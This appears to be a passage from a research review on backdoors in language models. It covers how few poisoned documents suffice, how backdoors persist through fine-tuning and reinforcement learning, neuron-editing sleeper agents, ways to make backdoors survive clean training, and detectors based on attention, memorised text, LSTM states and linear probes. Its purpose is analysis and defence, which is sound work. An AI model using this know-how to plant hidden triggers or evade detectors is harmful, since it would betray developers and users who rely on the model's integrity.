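The persistence ratio doesn't work well here. Straight after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 30.2% with the file path, because it hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format and raised the score to 92.0%, which would be a persistence of about 3. The score then hardly changed, at 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A test of the base model could easily have made the backdoor seem much weaker than it was.

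### How many documents an attacker needs

Hu and colleagues' attacker must supply about 500,000 documents to poison 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for a simpler attack, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. They pretrained dense transformers of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

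Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another dense transformer, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In a similar experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose architecture isn't public, a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German reached an attack success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size.

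The number of poisoned examples needed still depended on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its original value, the number needed for an 80% attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90. Developers often train different architectures at different learning rates, so a Mamba model that needed four times as much poison as a transformer might have needed it only because it was trained at a lower learning rate.

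### Count, rate and model size

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents suffice at every model size, while Hu and colleagues found larger models much easier to poison. What each group held constant partly explains the difference. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents while the model and the clean data grew together. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, only the model grew, so both the number and the proportion of poisoned documents stayed the same. If a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, and extra clean text weakens the backdoor somewhat, the two effects could roughly cancel in Souly and colleagues' experiment and leave a clear size effect in Hu and colleagues'. Souly and colleagues consider their results compatible with earlier work that found larger models more susceptible.

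Hu and colleagues also trained a few models with more clean text for the larger ones, as Souly and colleagues had done. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, at least one of 32 tries succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The size trend disappears, but each figure comes from one run, and runs of the same model can differ by as much as these figures do.

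The two groups' measures also differ. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every size. Once a model's output is gibberish, the attack can hardly become more successful, so this test could easily miss an advantage for larger models. Hu and colleagues' size trend did not come from their generous 32-try measure. For the file path, the 32-try score rose only sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share of successful single tries rose about 70-fold.

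In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents produced no successes at any model size they tried. But their documents were only about 200 tokens each, going by the rates they report, while those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. It would take about 2,100 of the short documents to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 of the long ones. Even with 2,500 short documents, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore worked reliably when the attacker wanted gibberish from a base model, but almost never when the attacker wanted a particular command from a trained agent.

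The difficulty of the behaviour and the later clean training probably both contributed to that drop. An experimenter could separate their effects by putting Souly and colleagues' gibberish models through Hu and colleagues' post-training. Until someone does, 250 documents is best read as the number needed for one simple behaviour, measured before any post-training, not as a general threshold.

When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that spreading the same examples over more batches provides more updates.

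### Starting from someone else's model

Many developers start from a model someone else pretrained, and can inherit a backdoor with it. Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) can lead a coding agent to run malicious code.

An attacker who can alter a checkpoint may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that these neurons rarely activate and that the altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. An attacker could gain the access needed through a compromised account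 or storage system, so models that a company develops itself are also at risk. Microsoft has not observed attackers using the technique. Detecting the edits reliably requires comparing the model with its original parameters, so it is important to know where a model came from.

Clean training should rarely change neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, so an edit to those neurons might survive well, for the same reason that a backdoor in an idle expert might. A dense model can therefore have dormant parts too, although it has no router to show where they are.

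Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well a backdoor survives when a developer unknowingly builds on a backdoored model. They planted the same backdoor in three Qwen coding models (3B, 7B and 30B). A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of successful programming sessions and applied reinforcement learning on further programming tasks.

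At first, the backdoor worked on all 100 test prompts in every model. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell to 8% for the 3B model, 20% for the 7B and 7% for the 30B. These figures come from one try per prompt. Reinforcement learning then barely changed the rates, to 7%, 20% and 8% respectively.

Reinforcement learning probably did not remove the backdoor for two reasons. The reward depended on solving the task, and the tasks presumably did not contain the trigger, so nothing penalised the hidden behaviour. The learning rate was also 100 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. The low learning rate can't be the only reason, because Hu and colleagues' backdoors also survived reinforcement learning at half the rate they used for fine-tuning.

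In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The increase is six prompts out of 100, which could be chance. Hubinger and colleagues also recorded a slight increase in one of their configurations, and thought noise or the model's improved ability might explain it.

More clean fine-tuning helped much more when the data were new. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the 7B model's attack success rate from 20% to 17%. Starting from about that point, 3,100 updates on records the model hadn't trained on before lowered it to 2%. The new records came from failed sessions, so novelty may not be the only cause. But a model that already fits its training data closely changes little when trained on them again, so a backdoor would also remain mostly intact.

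### Which backdoors later training removes

Zhan and colleagues looked for properties of the backdoored model that go with survival. Write L for the backdoor loss, which is low when the model finds the attacker's output very likely after the trigger. One step of clean training changes it by approximately

change in L ≈ −η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

where η is the learning rate, g_backdoor is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and g_clean is the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. If the product of the two gradients is negative, clean training raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor without containing any poison. If it is zero, the backdoor stays as it is, as in the toy classifier with an unused input.

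The first property they measured is strength, defined as −log L before clean training starts. The second is compatibility, the product of the gradients divided by the length of g_backdoor. Both correlated with persistence. Among versions of 7B with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest had up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. The formula holds only for a small step, and the gradients change during training, so these measurements show a tendency but can't forecast whether a given backdoor will survive.

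Initial ASR is a poor guide to a backdoor's strength, because it reaches 100% long before the loss stops falling. Souly and colleagues saw this when they gave poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. All the backdoors started with an ASR close to 100%, but they faded at different speeds depending on how the poison was spread over the batches.

Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor before release so that it better survives fine-tuning. This preparation raised the 7B model's attack success rate after fine-tuning to 74%, compared with 20% without it, a larger difference than any between their three models.

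Compatibility may also explain why similar clean training removes some backdoors and not others. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor with an ASR above 90%, planted among examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Clean DPO deactivated it at all three model sizes tested. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection of safety examples, but their backdoor was unaffected. Those examples teach a model how to answer harmful requests, which the first backdoor concerned, but they hardly touch the computer commands that Hu and colleagues' backdoor concerned.

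Two other results fit this pattern. The backdoors that mostly failed to persist in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also concerned harmful requests. Souly and colleagues reduced the attack success rate of their German-language backdoor in Pythia almost to zero by fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English, which directly opposes the backdoor. Developers who don't know what a backdoor does can't choose clean data to oppose it, so ordinary post-training would probably reduce the rate less.

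Even unrelated training can weaken a backdoor somewhat. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input and makes a model reveal its hidden instructions. After fine-tuning on news classification, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the news task was normal. The attack exploits positional encoding, the information about word order that transformers add to their tokens. Mamba doesn't use positional encoding, so a similar backdoor in Mamba would have to track length in the hidden state.

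Some backdoors that would survive fine-tuning can be lost in distillation, where a new model (the student) learns to copy an existing one (the teacher). *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in image classifiers but nearly vanished from students trained on clean images. Clean images hardly activate the parts of the teacher that respond to such triggers, so the student has little to copy. In fine-tuning, the same inactivity protects the backdoor. Backdoors built on features common in ordinary images did carry over to the student. A developer who distils a suspect transformer into a Mamba model might therefore lose a backdoor with an artificial trigger, but because of the distillation rather than the change of architecture.

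### One backdoor in dense and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the detailed evidence on whether backdoors persist in language models comes from dense transformers. Hu and colleagues tested only dense transformers, as did Souly and colleagues except for GPT-3.5-turbo. These experiments measure the effects of size, data and training, but can't show whether backdoors persist more in one architecture than another.

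Zhan and colleagues come closest to applying the same backdoor and the same clean training recipe to two architectures. Their 3B and 7B models are dense transformers from the Qwen2.5 generation. Their 30B model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, first after supervised fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning.

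| Model | Architecture | Strength | Compatibility | ASR, trigger at a random place | ASR, trigger at the first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Dense | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8 → 7 | 0 → 0 |
| 7B | Dense | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20 → 20 | 2 → 2 |
| 30B | MoE | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7 → 8 | 6 → 12 |

The MoE model's backdoor persisted about as well as the 3B model's and less well than the 7B model's when the trigger was in a random position. It persisted best of the three when the trigger was in the first position. These results give little support to the idea that experts shelter a backdoor from clean training. But the attacker did not target idle experts, as BadMoE's attacker does, and the clean programming data probably activated many of the same experts as the trigger.

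The comparison is also confounded because the MoE model has more total parameters, belongs to a later generation and was already far better at programming. Before the attack, it solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems, while the dense models solved none. Planting the backdoor cut that to 6.7%, a drop that any owner who knew the original figure would notice. The 3B model uses a similar number of parameters per token, and the two models' results at a random place are nearly identical. No dense model matches the MoE model in total size.

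The 7B model also started with the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, which could explain its higher ASR even if architecture had no effect. However, compatibility depends on the scale of a model's gradients, so its values may not be strictly comparable between models. The ASR figures appear to come from one training run per model, and the 13-point gap is well within the variation of almost 60 points that Hu and colleagues found between runs of a single model size.

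The closest evidence for recurrent models comes from an experiment that pruned the DreamerV3 world model and retrained it on clean data, but that experiment had no transformer for comparison.

Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b would be a better pair to test, since they share a tokenizer and pretraining data. An experimenter could train the same backdoor into both until it was equally strong in each, which requires more than reaching an ASR of 100% in both. The experimenter could then fine-tune both models on the same clean data, using several random seeds. One clean dataset should be close to the backdoor's behaviour and another unrelated to it. Measuring compatibility at the start of fine-tuning would show whether clean training works against the backdoor more strongly in one architecture than in the other. The experimenter could also vary the distance between the trigger and the output, because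 clean fine-tuning on short texts might change how long Mamba's state retains information, and so disable a distant trigger while leaving a nearby one intact.

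## Detectors that read one architecture's internal signals

Later training often leaves a backdoor in place, so the owner of a suspect model needs a way to find it. Some detectors use a signal that only certain architectures produce. Transformers have attention weights, LSTMs and Mamba have a hidden state, and MoE models have routing records. Routing records did little to expose BadMoE, however.

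### Triggers that draw attention in BERT and vision transformers

An attention layer consists of several heads, which each compute their own set of attention weights. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, looked for heads that a trigger takes over. They call a head hijacked if, on enough test inputs,

(number of positions t at which a_(t,k) is the largest weight) / n > α

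where k is the trigger's position, n is the number of tokens and α is a threshold. In such a head, a large share of the tokens attend to the trigger more than to anything else.

They trained 2,500 BERT and ViT classifiers with 96 attention heads each, half of them poisoned. The table gives the percentages of poisoned and of clean models with at least one hijacked head, followed by the accuracy of a detector based on this signal.

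| Dataset | Network | Poisoned models | Clean models | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | BERT | 91.9 | 7.8 | 97 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | BERT | 92.0 | 3.0 | 94 |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | BERT | 75.0 | 10.0 | 95 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ViT | 96.3 | 64.3 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ViT | 99.3 | 17.7 | 99 |

A defender doesn't know the trigger, so the detector tries 5,486 neutral words and some phrases as candidates for BERT, and random pixel patterns for ViT. It keeps the candidates that push nearly all clean inputs of one class into the same wrong class. If any of these also hijacks a head, the detector reports a backdoor.

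The first filter uses only predictions, so it would work with any architecture. It probably accounts for much of the detector's accuracy on MNIST. The detector was right 97% of the time there, but so many clean MNIST models have a hijacked head that checking for one would by itself be right only about two-thirds of the time. Attention mattered more for text, because phrases often passed the first filter even in clean BERT models. The candidate list also made the task easier. Lyu and colleagues seem to have drawn the text triggers and the candidates from the same lexicon, so the detector might do worse against a trigger from elsewhere.

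Four earlier detectors designed for convolutional networks scored between 43% and 60% on the ViTs, where guessing gives 50%. The attention-based detector found nearly all of the backdoors, so these low scores don't show that backdoors are harder to find in transformers. Lyu and colleagues didn't run the older detectors on convolutional networks with the same triggers, so the triggers or settings may explain part of the failure.

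They switched off the hijacked heads to test whether the backdoor depends on them. In the ViTs, ASR fell by 55 to 68 points and clean accuracy by less than five. In the BERT models, ASR fell by only about 27 points and clean accuracy by about 20, so those models also relied substantially on the same heads for clean inputs. An attacker who controls training can also interfere with the signal. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes backdoors that several attention measures fail to expose.

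### Recovering triggers from memorised text

Trying candidate triggers from a list is impractical for a language model whose trigger can be any sequence of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 five-token sequences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by making the model reproduce text from its own poisoned training data. The scanner needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim.

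The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings. The poisoned models often produced memorised training examples, and reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

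Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

score = γ × (attention from the prompt to the candidate) + δ × (entropy of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. (The formula leaves out some corrections for degenerate outputs.) Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. A low total is therefore suspicious.

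Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts. It reports a backdoor if any candidate makes the model's answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or if it at least doubles the share of a coding model's answers that have security holes.

The attention term looks for a pattern almost opposite to the one Lyu and colleagues found. In these language models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. Part of the difference may come from how attention was measured. Lyu and colleagues counted individual heads, about 13 of the 96 in a poisoned film-review model, while Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over all heads in several layers, which could hide a few that attend strongly to the trigger. The models also work differently. BERT has to combine the whole text into one classification, but a generative model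 can attend to the trigger directly while it writes its answer. A rule that works for one kind of transformer may fail on another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, all dense transformers with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to produce a fixed hateful sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Even at a rate of 1%, the scanner would wrongly flag about 1,700 of the models that developers have built on Qwen.

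In three of the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, the search settled on a piece of the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because altered versions often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

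One detection in the insecure-code models is less convincing than the others. The candidate trigger was a code fragment that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. But a code fragment might have the same effect on an unpoisoned model, and they report results for clean models only on the fixed-sentence test.

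### Backdoors that leave little memorised text

The poison was unusually easy to memorise in these experiments because half of the fine-tuning examples contained it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a different backdoor would also show up in a model's outputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer with a villain's quotations when a user expressed obsession with a series of novels. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated the backdoor.

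This tests the scanner's premise but not the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one plain sampling setting and stopped each output after 30 tokens. Their trigger was a meaning that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. The lower poisoning rate, the kind of trigger and the simpler sampling could each explain the result.

Poison in pretraining data may be even harder to recover this way. The scanner's opening prompt works because it matches the text just before the trigger in the fine-tuning examples. Hu and colleagues' prose documents have no chat formatting, so that prompt might never lead the model to reproduce them.

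Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also can't scan a model available only through an online interface.

### Triggers that use ordinary language heads

Detectors that look for abnormal attention have less to find if a trigger works through attention heads that the model already uses. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), using Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers deliberately put harmless triggers into the pretraining data. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

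Lasnier and colleagues gave the model an English text followed by a fake trigger. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output after the real trigger and measured

effect = log p(y, with the replacement) − log p(y, without it)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large effect means that the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that carry language in ordinary use, they did the same with French or German text in place of the trigger.

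Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten strongest heads on each list. The Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were on both lists. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. They conclude that detectors looking for unusual internal activity may miss some poisoned models, because an active French head is normal in a model that handles French.

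But four to seven of the strongest trigger heads were not among the ten strongest language heads, so some unusual activity may remain. The model could also already switch languages, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing heads in the same way.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language-switching triggers with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, so a trigger can leave a clear internal trace even if it works through ordinary heads. However, the researchers could compare prompts with and without the trigger because they knew what it was, and a defender usually doesn't.

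The problem may be worse for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding the trigger makes the model's internal values for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. A detector that looks for unusual values would tend to miss such a request.

### Scoring words by the hidden state of an LSTM

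In an LSTM, a defender can measure how much each word changes the memory. Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, used this to find poisoned training examples. They score the i-th word of a text as

f_i = max |h_i − h_(i−1)| + max |h_end − h′_end|

where h_i is the hidden state after that word, h_end is the state at the end of the text, and h′_end is the final state when the network reads the text without the word. Each "max" takes the largest change in any component. The first term measures the word's immediate effect and the second its effect on the final state, which the classifier uses.

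The method keeps the five highest-scoring words from each training example. It then ranks every combination of word and label by

(average score) × log₁₀(m) × log₁₀(s/m)

where m is the number of examples in which the word made the top five, and s is the square of a tenth of the dataset's size. For 25,500 examples, the two logarithms multiply to 0 for a word that appears once, 5.8 for ten appearances, 11.1 for 500 and 11.3 for 10,000. They mainly exclude rare words, and among common words the average score decides. The method deletes every example that has the top-ranked word among its five, and the defender trains a new model on the rest.

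Chen and Dai tested it on bidirectional LSTMs with six trigger sentences per dataset. The table shows the lowest and highest results, in percent, and the share of examples the method deleted from an unpoisoned dataset.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples removed | ASR before | ASR after | Deleted from clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 98.0–100 | 98.0–99.8 | 9.7–14.7 | 0.9 |
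| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 2 | 97.5–100 | 97.4–100 | 0.0–2.1 | 6.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 3 | 91.8–99.8 | 92.6–96.5 | 1.0–2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reuters (news topics) | 4 | 95.0–100 | 97.5–99.9 | 0.3–11.7 | 2.0 |

The remaining attack success rate on IMDB is about what ordinary mistakes would produce, since the retrained models misclassify roughly 13% of clean reviews. In every test, at least 90% of the deleted examples were poisoned. Filtering clean data did little harm on three datasets, but lowered accuracy on 20 Newsgroups from 81.6% to 78.6%.

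The method suits a developer who still has the training data, but not someone who has downloaded a finished model. Chen and Dai also assumed a single backdoor and used fixed sentences as triggers. A trigger like the unusual grammatical structure that Qi and colleagues used needn't contain any particular word, so the method would probably miss it.

It is unclear how much the method depends on the LSTM. Only the first term of the word score needs a recurrent network. A defender could compute the second term for a transformer by deleting a word and measuring the change in the vector the classifier uses. Chen and Dai reported results only for the two terms together and tested no transformer, so their success doesn't show that backdoors are easier to find in LSTMs.

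### What could carry over to Mamba

Mamba has no attention weights in the usual sense, but a defender with the model's files can record the step sizes and the state at every token. In the single-component version of Mamba, the immediate effect that Chen and Dai measure would be the size of

h_t − h_(t−1) = g_t (x_t − h_(t−1))

where g_t grows with the step size. A trigger that the model has learned to write strongly into its state should therefore have both a large step size and a large immediate effect.

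Harmless tokens can have these too, because selection is meant to write important tokens strongly. An immediate effect may also vanish quickly if a token with a large step size follows. Deleting the token and comparing the final states would show what lasted, but this requires an extra run for every token tested.

A defender could also derive something like attention weights from Mamba's equations. Writing out the recurrence from the first token gives

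y_t = Σ_(s≤t) w_(t,s) x_s,  w_(t,s) = C_t Ā_t Ā_(t−1) … Ā_(s+1) B̄_s

which has the same form as attention. In the earlier retention example, the trigger's weight would be more than 300 times that of any filler token. In principle, the test for hijacked heads could work on these weights. But they can be negative, they don't add up to 1, and every channel of every layer has its own set. Mamba-2.8b has more than 300,000 such sets, compared with 96 heads in the BERT models, so many would probably look unusual by chance.

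These ideas remain suggestions. A non-exhaustive search found no backdoor detector that uses Mamba's step sizes or states. *Fourier-KAN-Mamba* (2025) uses similar mathematics and argues that the step size can amplify Mamba's response to abnormal inputs, which would help to detect anomalies in measurements over time. But a backdoor's trigger can be a normal input, such as the year in the coding example. Related experiments on recurrent models don't show whether such a detector would work either. Le Mercier and colleagues measured the outputs of Mamba's layers during overwriting, but in models without a backdoor. Yang and colleagues found lasting values in an LSTM agent, not in Mamba.

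Much of the Haystack scanner could probably run on a Mamba chat model without changes. Sampling memorised text, finding recurring strings and testing their effect on the output don't require attention. Only one of the three terms in the score uses attention, and a defender could drop it or replace it with the weights derived above. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted that term at 0.2 for fixed sentences and 0.6 for insecure code, so losing it might matter more for code. The scanner would also need Mamba to memorise poisoned examples about as readily as a transformer does, and whether it does is unknown.

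The persistence experiment suggested for Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b could also test these signals if the experimenter fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same data without the poison. The unpoisoned copies are needed because harmless fine-tuning also changes internal signals, as it did with routing in MoE models. Comparing the copies would show whether Mamba's step sizes and states separate poisoned models from clean ones as well as Pythia's attention does.

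Attention-based detectors would need to be tested separately on hybrid models. They can still read a hybrid model's attention layers, but in a mostly recurrent model such as Qwen3.5, a trigger's influence might travel mainly through the recurrent state, and a detector that reads only attention could miss it.

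## Detectors that can be applied to any architecture

Some detectors need only a model's activations, the internal values that it computes while processing an input. These methods can in principle work on any architecture, because modern language models organise their activations in much the same way. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector:

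x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the vector before layer l, and F_l may be attention, a Mamba block or a set of experts. A defender with the model's files can record x_l in every case.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes this vector as its input. One common version averages the vectors for examples of one kind and subtracts the average for examples of another kind to get a direction d. The score for a new input with vector x is d · x. If the two averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), d is (2, 0), and the score depends only on the first component of x. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a random input with the property being detected scores higher than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

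### Probes on Mamba and a similar transformer

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether methods developed for transformers also work on recurrent language models. In the experiment closest to a backdoor, they used BTLM-3b, a transformer, and a version of Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model of similar size pretrained on the same text collection. They fine-tuned both on eleven tasks, each with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one name and to make systematic errors when it contained another, so the second name acted as a trigger.

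The researchers trained probes on easy questions without the trigger and applied them to hard questions with it. They scored the probes only on questions where the correct answer differed from the one the model had learned to give. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore means the probe recovers some of the correct answers even though the model has learned to give wrong ones.

They also built an anomaly detector, which collects the probe's outputs from all layers into a vector v and computes

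distance = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

where μ and Σ are the average and covariance of v on easy questions without the trigger. A large distance marks an unusual input. The table gives the average AUROC over the eleven tasks for both uses. (These averages come from the task-by-task results, which disagree with the paper's summary table in two places.)

| Type of probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
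|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on paired answers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Probes recovered correct answers slightly better from Mamba, but the anomaly detector worked slightly better on the transformer. Two other kinds of probe, which need no labels, showed the same pattern.

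Results vary between tasks much more than these averages suggest. The difference of averages scored higher on Mamba in six tasks and lower in five, and a single set of science questions accounts for about four-fifths of Mamba's overall lead. Logistic regression scored higher on Mamba in ten of the eleven tasks. The anomaly detector was almost perfect on the transformer in seven tasks but scored only 0.52 to 0.67 in the other four, and it scored higher on Mamba in all four. Each task and architecture had only one fine-tuned model, so differences of a few hundredths could easily come from chance or from the choice of tasks.

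The anomaly scores also need a control. Every triggered prompt contained a name that did not appear in the prompts that defined "normal", so the detector may have responded partly to the name itself rather than to the wrong answers the name triggered. Running the same test on models that were not trained to make these errors would show how much the name alone contributes.

Paulo and colleagues did not fine-tune RWKV on these tasks, so its results are only indirectly relevant to backdoors. They used a 7-billion-parameter RWKV to test steering, adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For some behaviours, steering had a smaller effect on RWKV than on a Llama transformer of the same size, but the effect was more consistent across layers. In the smaller models, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM. Adding a direction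 to the hidden state instead of the residual stream also worked in RWKV and Mamba.

Paulo and colleagues also trained a "tuned lens" on Mamba, RWKV and transformers. For each layer, this method learns a linear map from the residual stream to a prediction of the next token. The predictions improved steadily with depth in all three. Mamba's were worse than the others' at the same relative depth, but they suspect this is because Mamba uses the same token vectors for input and output, which is unrelated to recurrence.

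### Sparse autoencoders on Mamba and Pythia

To train a probe, a defender needs labelled examples of the property in question. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It computes a set of feature values h from each activation vector x and uses them to rebuild the vector:

h = ReLU(W x + b),  x̂ = V h + c

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |h_i|

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂, and the second pushes most of the feature values h_i to zero. A feature that is active only when the trigger appears would be a useful warning, if the defender could pick it out from thousands of others.

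*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared such features in Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Neither model had a backdoor. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, the researchers found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard index, counting shared tokens instead of shared heads. All but three Mamba features had a match above 0.35. They concluded that the two architectures learn nearly the same concepts.

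The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The highest score for any feature was 0.41, so even the best-matched pair was active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either. There was also no chance baseline, which matters because two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score about 0.33. A score of 0.35 is far above chance if the features are rarely active, as they are meant to be, but it may be close to chance if many are active much of the time.

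Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba feature that responded to several unrelated things, including times in tables, slashes in web addresses and hyphens. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine different kinds of unusual formatting. If that were common, a trigger might share a feature with harmless text and be harder to spot. But Pythia's autoencoder had 32,768 features, almost three times as many as Mamba's, and a smaller set of features has to combine more things in any architecture.

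### Probes that predict a sleeper agent's behaviour

Activation-based detection of actual backdoors has a longer record in transformers. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic applied probes to Hubinger and colleagues' models. The researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, recorded a middle layer's activations for the answers "no" and "yes", and used the difference as the probe's direction. They didn't need to know the trigger or the unsafe code to build the probe.

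The probe read only the last token of a prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated prompts that would lead to unsafe code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the models with other backdoors.

A probe with a high AUROC may still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because triggers may be rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the probe flags 1% of ordinary prompts, a defender gets about 100 false alarms for every real one.

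Two controls help explain why such a simple method worked. On a model without the backdoor, the same probe did not separate the prompts, so the backdoor training must have created the signal. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Although a defender couldn't have known which one to choose, this shows that the backdoor had a large effect on the activations. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts differed mainly by whether the backdoor would activate. On other questions, where the year didn't change the model's behaviour, it made little difference to the activations, so the signal didn't just reflect the year.

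Anthropic warned that this strong signal might come from how its researchers inserted the backdoor. The result therefore shows that probes can work very well on one family of deliberately trained backdoors, but not that they would detect a backdoor planted through a small amount of poisoned data.

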